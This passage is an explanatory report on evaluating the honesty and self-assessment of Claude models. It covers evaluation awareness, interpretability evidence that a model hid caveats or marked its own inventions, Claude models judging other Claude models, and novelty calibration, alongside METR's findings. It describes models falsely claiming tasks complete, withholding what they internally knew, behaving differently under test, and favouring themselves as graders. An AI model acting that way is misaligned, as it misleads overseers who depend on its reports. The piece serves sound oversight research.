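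The same problem affects tests of finished models. Anthropic examined the activations of Mythos 5.2, released in November, during simulated conversations and tasks. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic offers little information on whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If it makes a model more candid, test scores will overstate how honest its reports are in use. The records of everyday work by staff are probably less exposed to this problem, which is a reason to give them more weight than the small tests.

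Anthropic has also looked for knowledge that the reports omit, using a tool that translates activations into short descriptions, mostly on worrying transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In some, the descriptions suggested that the model had left out a caveat it internally treated as important, or had made something up and internally marked it as invented. In others, they suggested that it treated its own introspective answer as a rehearsed performance. If these descriptions are right, the model had information about its own false reports that it didn't disclose, as some experiments with probes also suggest. But the tool can invent descriptions, as Anthropic warned in the June card, so these cases are worth following up but don't prove this.

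### Claude as a judge of Claude

Many of these results depend on Claude models as graders. For Anthropic's broad audit of Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and a variant of it set up about 4,100 test sessions, playing the users and simulating the tools. Mythos 5 then scored the transcripts. By its scores, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that a task was complete.

The judge, Mythos 5, rated its successor, Mythos 5.1, as more honest than earlier models, including itself, so it wasn't simply favouring itself. It is harder to rule out that the two models miss the same problems. If both overlook a necessary check, Mythos 5.1 will claim success without it and Mythos 5 will accept the claim. Anthropic lists other gaps in the audit, including very long tasks and work by several models together. False reports often occur under these conditions, and the failed release involved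 both, since the session ran to more than 400 turns and Claude had copied an error from another instance.

The audit also scores self-serving bias, meaning unprompted treatment that favours the model or its developer. This is broader than self-preference in grading, and most sessions give the model little opportunity to show it. Anthropic therefore advises using such scores mainly to compare models. *Section 4a*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that self-serving bias had reached a new low. The remaining bias was mostly reluctance to criticise Anthropic, with little sign of loyalty to the particular model. A low score doesn't show that a model judges its own work well, since the model could treat every company fairly and still approve its own faulty code.

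In a separate experiment that comes closer to self-assessment, Anthropic gave Claude models transcripts of bad behaviour, such as misleading output, and told them that either Claude or another company's model had produced each one. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, but the bias was only 0.1 points out of 10, too small to explain much of the difference between models in the audit. However, the experiment detects only the effect of the label. If a model were lenient because it shared a misunderstanding found in the transcript, it would be equally lenient under either label, and the experiment would miss this.

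### Judging whether an idea is new

A claim that an idea is original is much harder to check than a claim that a program works, which can usually be tested by running the program. Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2 to plan work in scenarios, including one about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's conclusion that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and to the importance of technical details. It overestimated how new a small variation on existing work was, and cited literature that was only loosely relevant. Anthropic still judged it highly capable of supporting literature reviews and computational analysis.

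"Calibrated" has a looser meaning here than in the tests of stated confidence. Nobody compared the model's confidence figures with a record of which ideas were new, so the finding is an overall judgement with no measured error. But it fits a pattern in earlier models. In similar exercises, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave overly optimistic timelines that reviewers repeatedly made it revise. It also detected flaws in plans and then carried out those plans without fixing the flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave estimates without hedging and drew up plans that ignored limits on staff and laboratory space. It almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misreported what the cited work had found, a mistake that only a reader who knows the field is likely to catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, also from September, reports no improvement on several of Mythos 5.1's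 weaknesses in biology.

In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. But a model can produce new results without being good at recognising how new they are. Anthropic also reports that testers found version 5.2 communicated more clearly than earlier versions. Clearer writing makes a sound idea easier to assess, but in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised readers' confidence in right and wrong answers alike. A clear argument that a minor variation is original might also raise the confidence of readers who don't know the field.

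Outside evaluators have seen a similar divide between work with clear feedback and work that needs judgement. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, METR (2026) saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR found that Mythos 5.1 performed impressively at training a small language model quickly, a task where progress is easy to measure. The model remained below expert level in the two tests that required the most judgement, one on open-ended research and one on conceptual arguments.

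In its November summary, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR based this partly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the text before METR approved it. The assessments are therefore a useful second opinion, though not fully independent.

The argument from easy checking would lead us to expect this divide. A model has to judge whether an idea is new or worth pursuing using the same knowledge of the field and sense of what matters there that it used to produce the idea.
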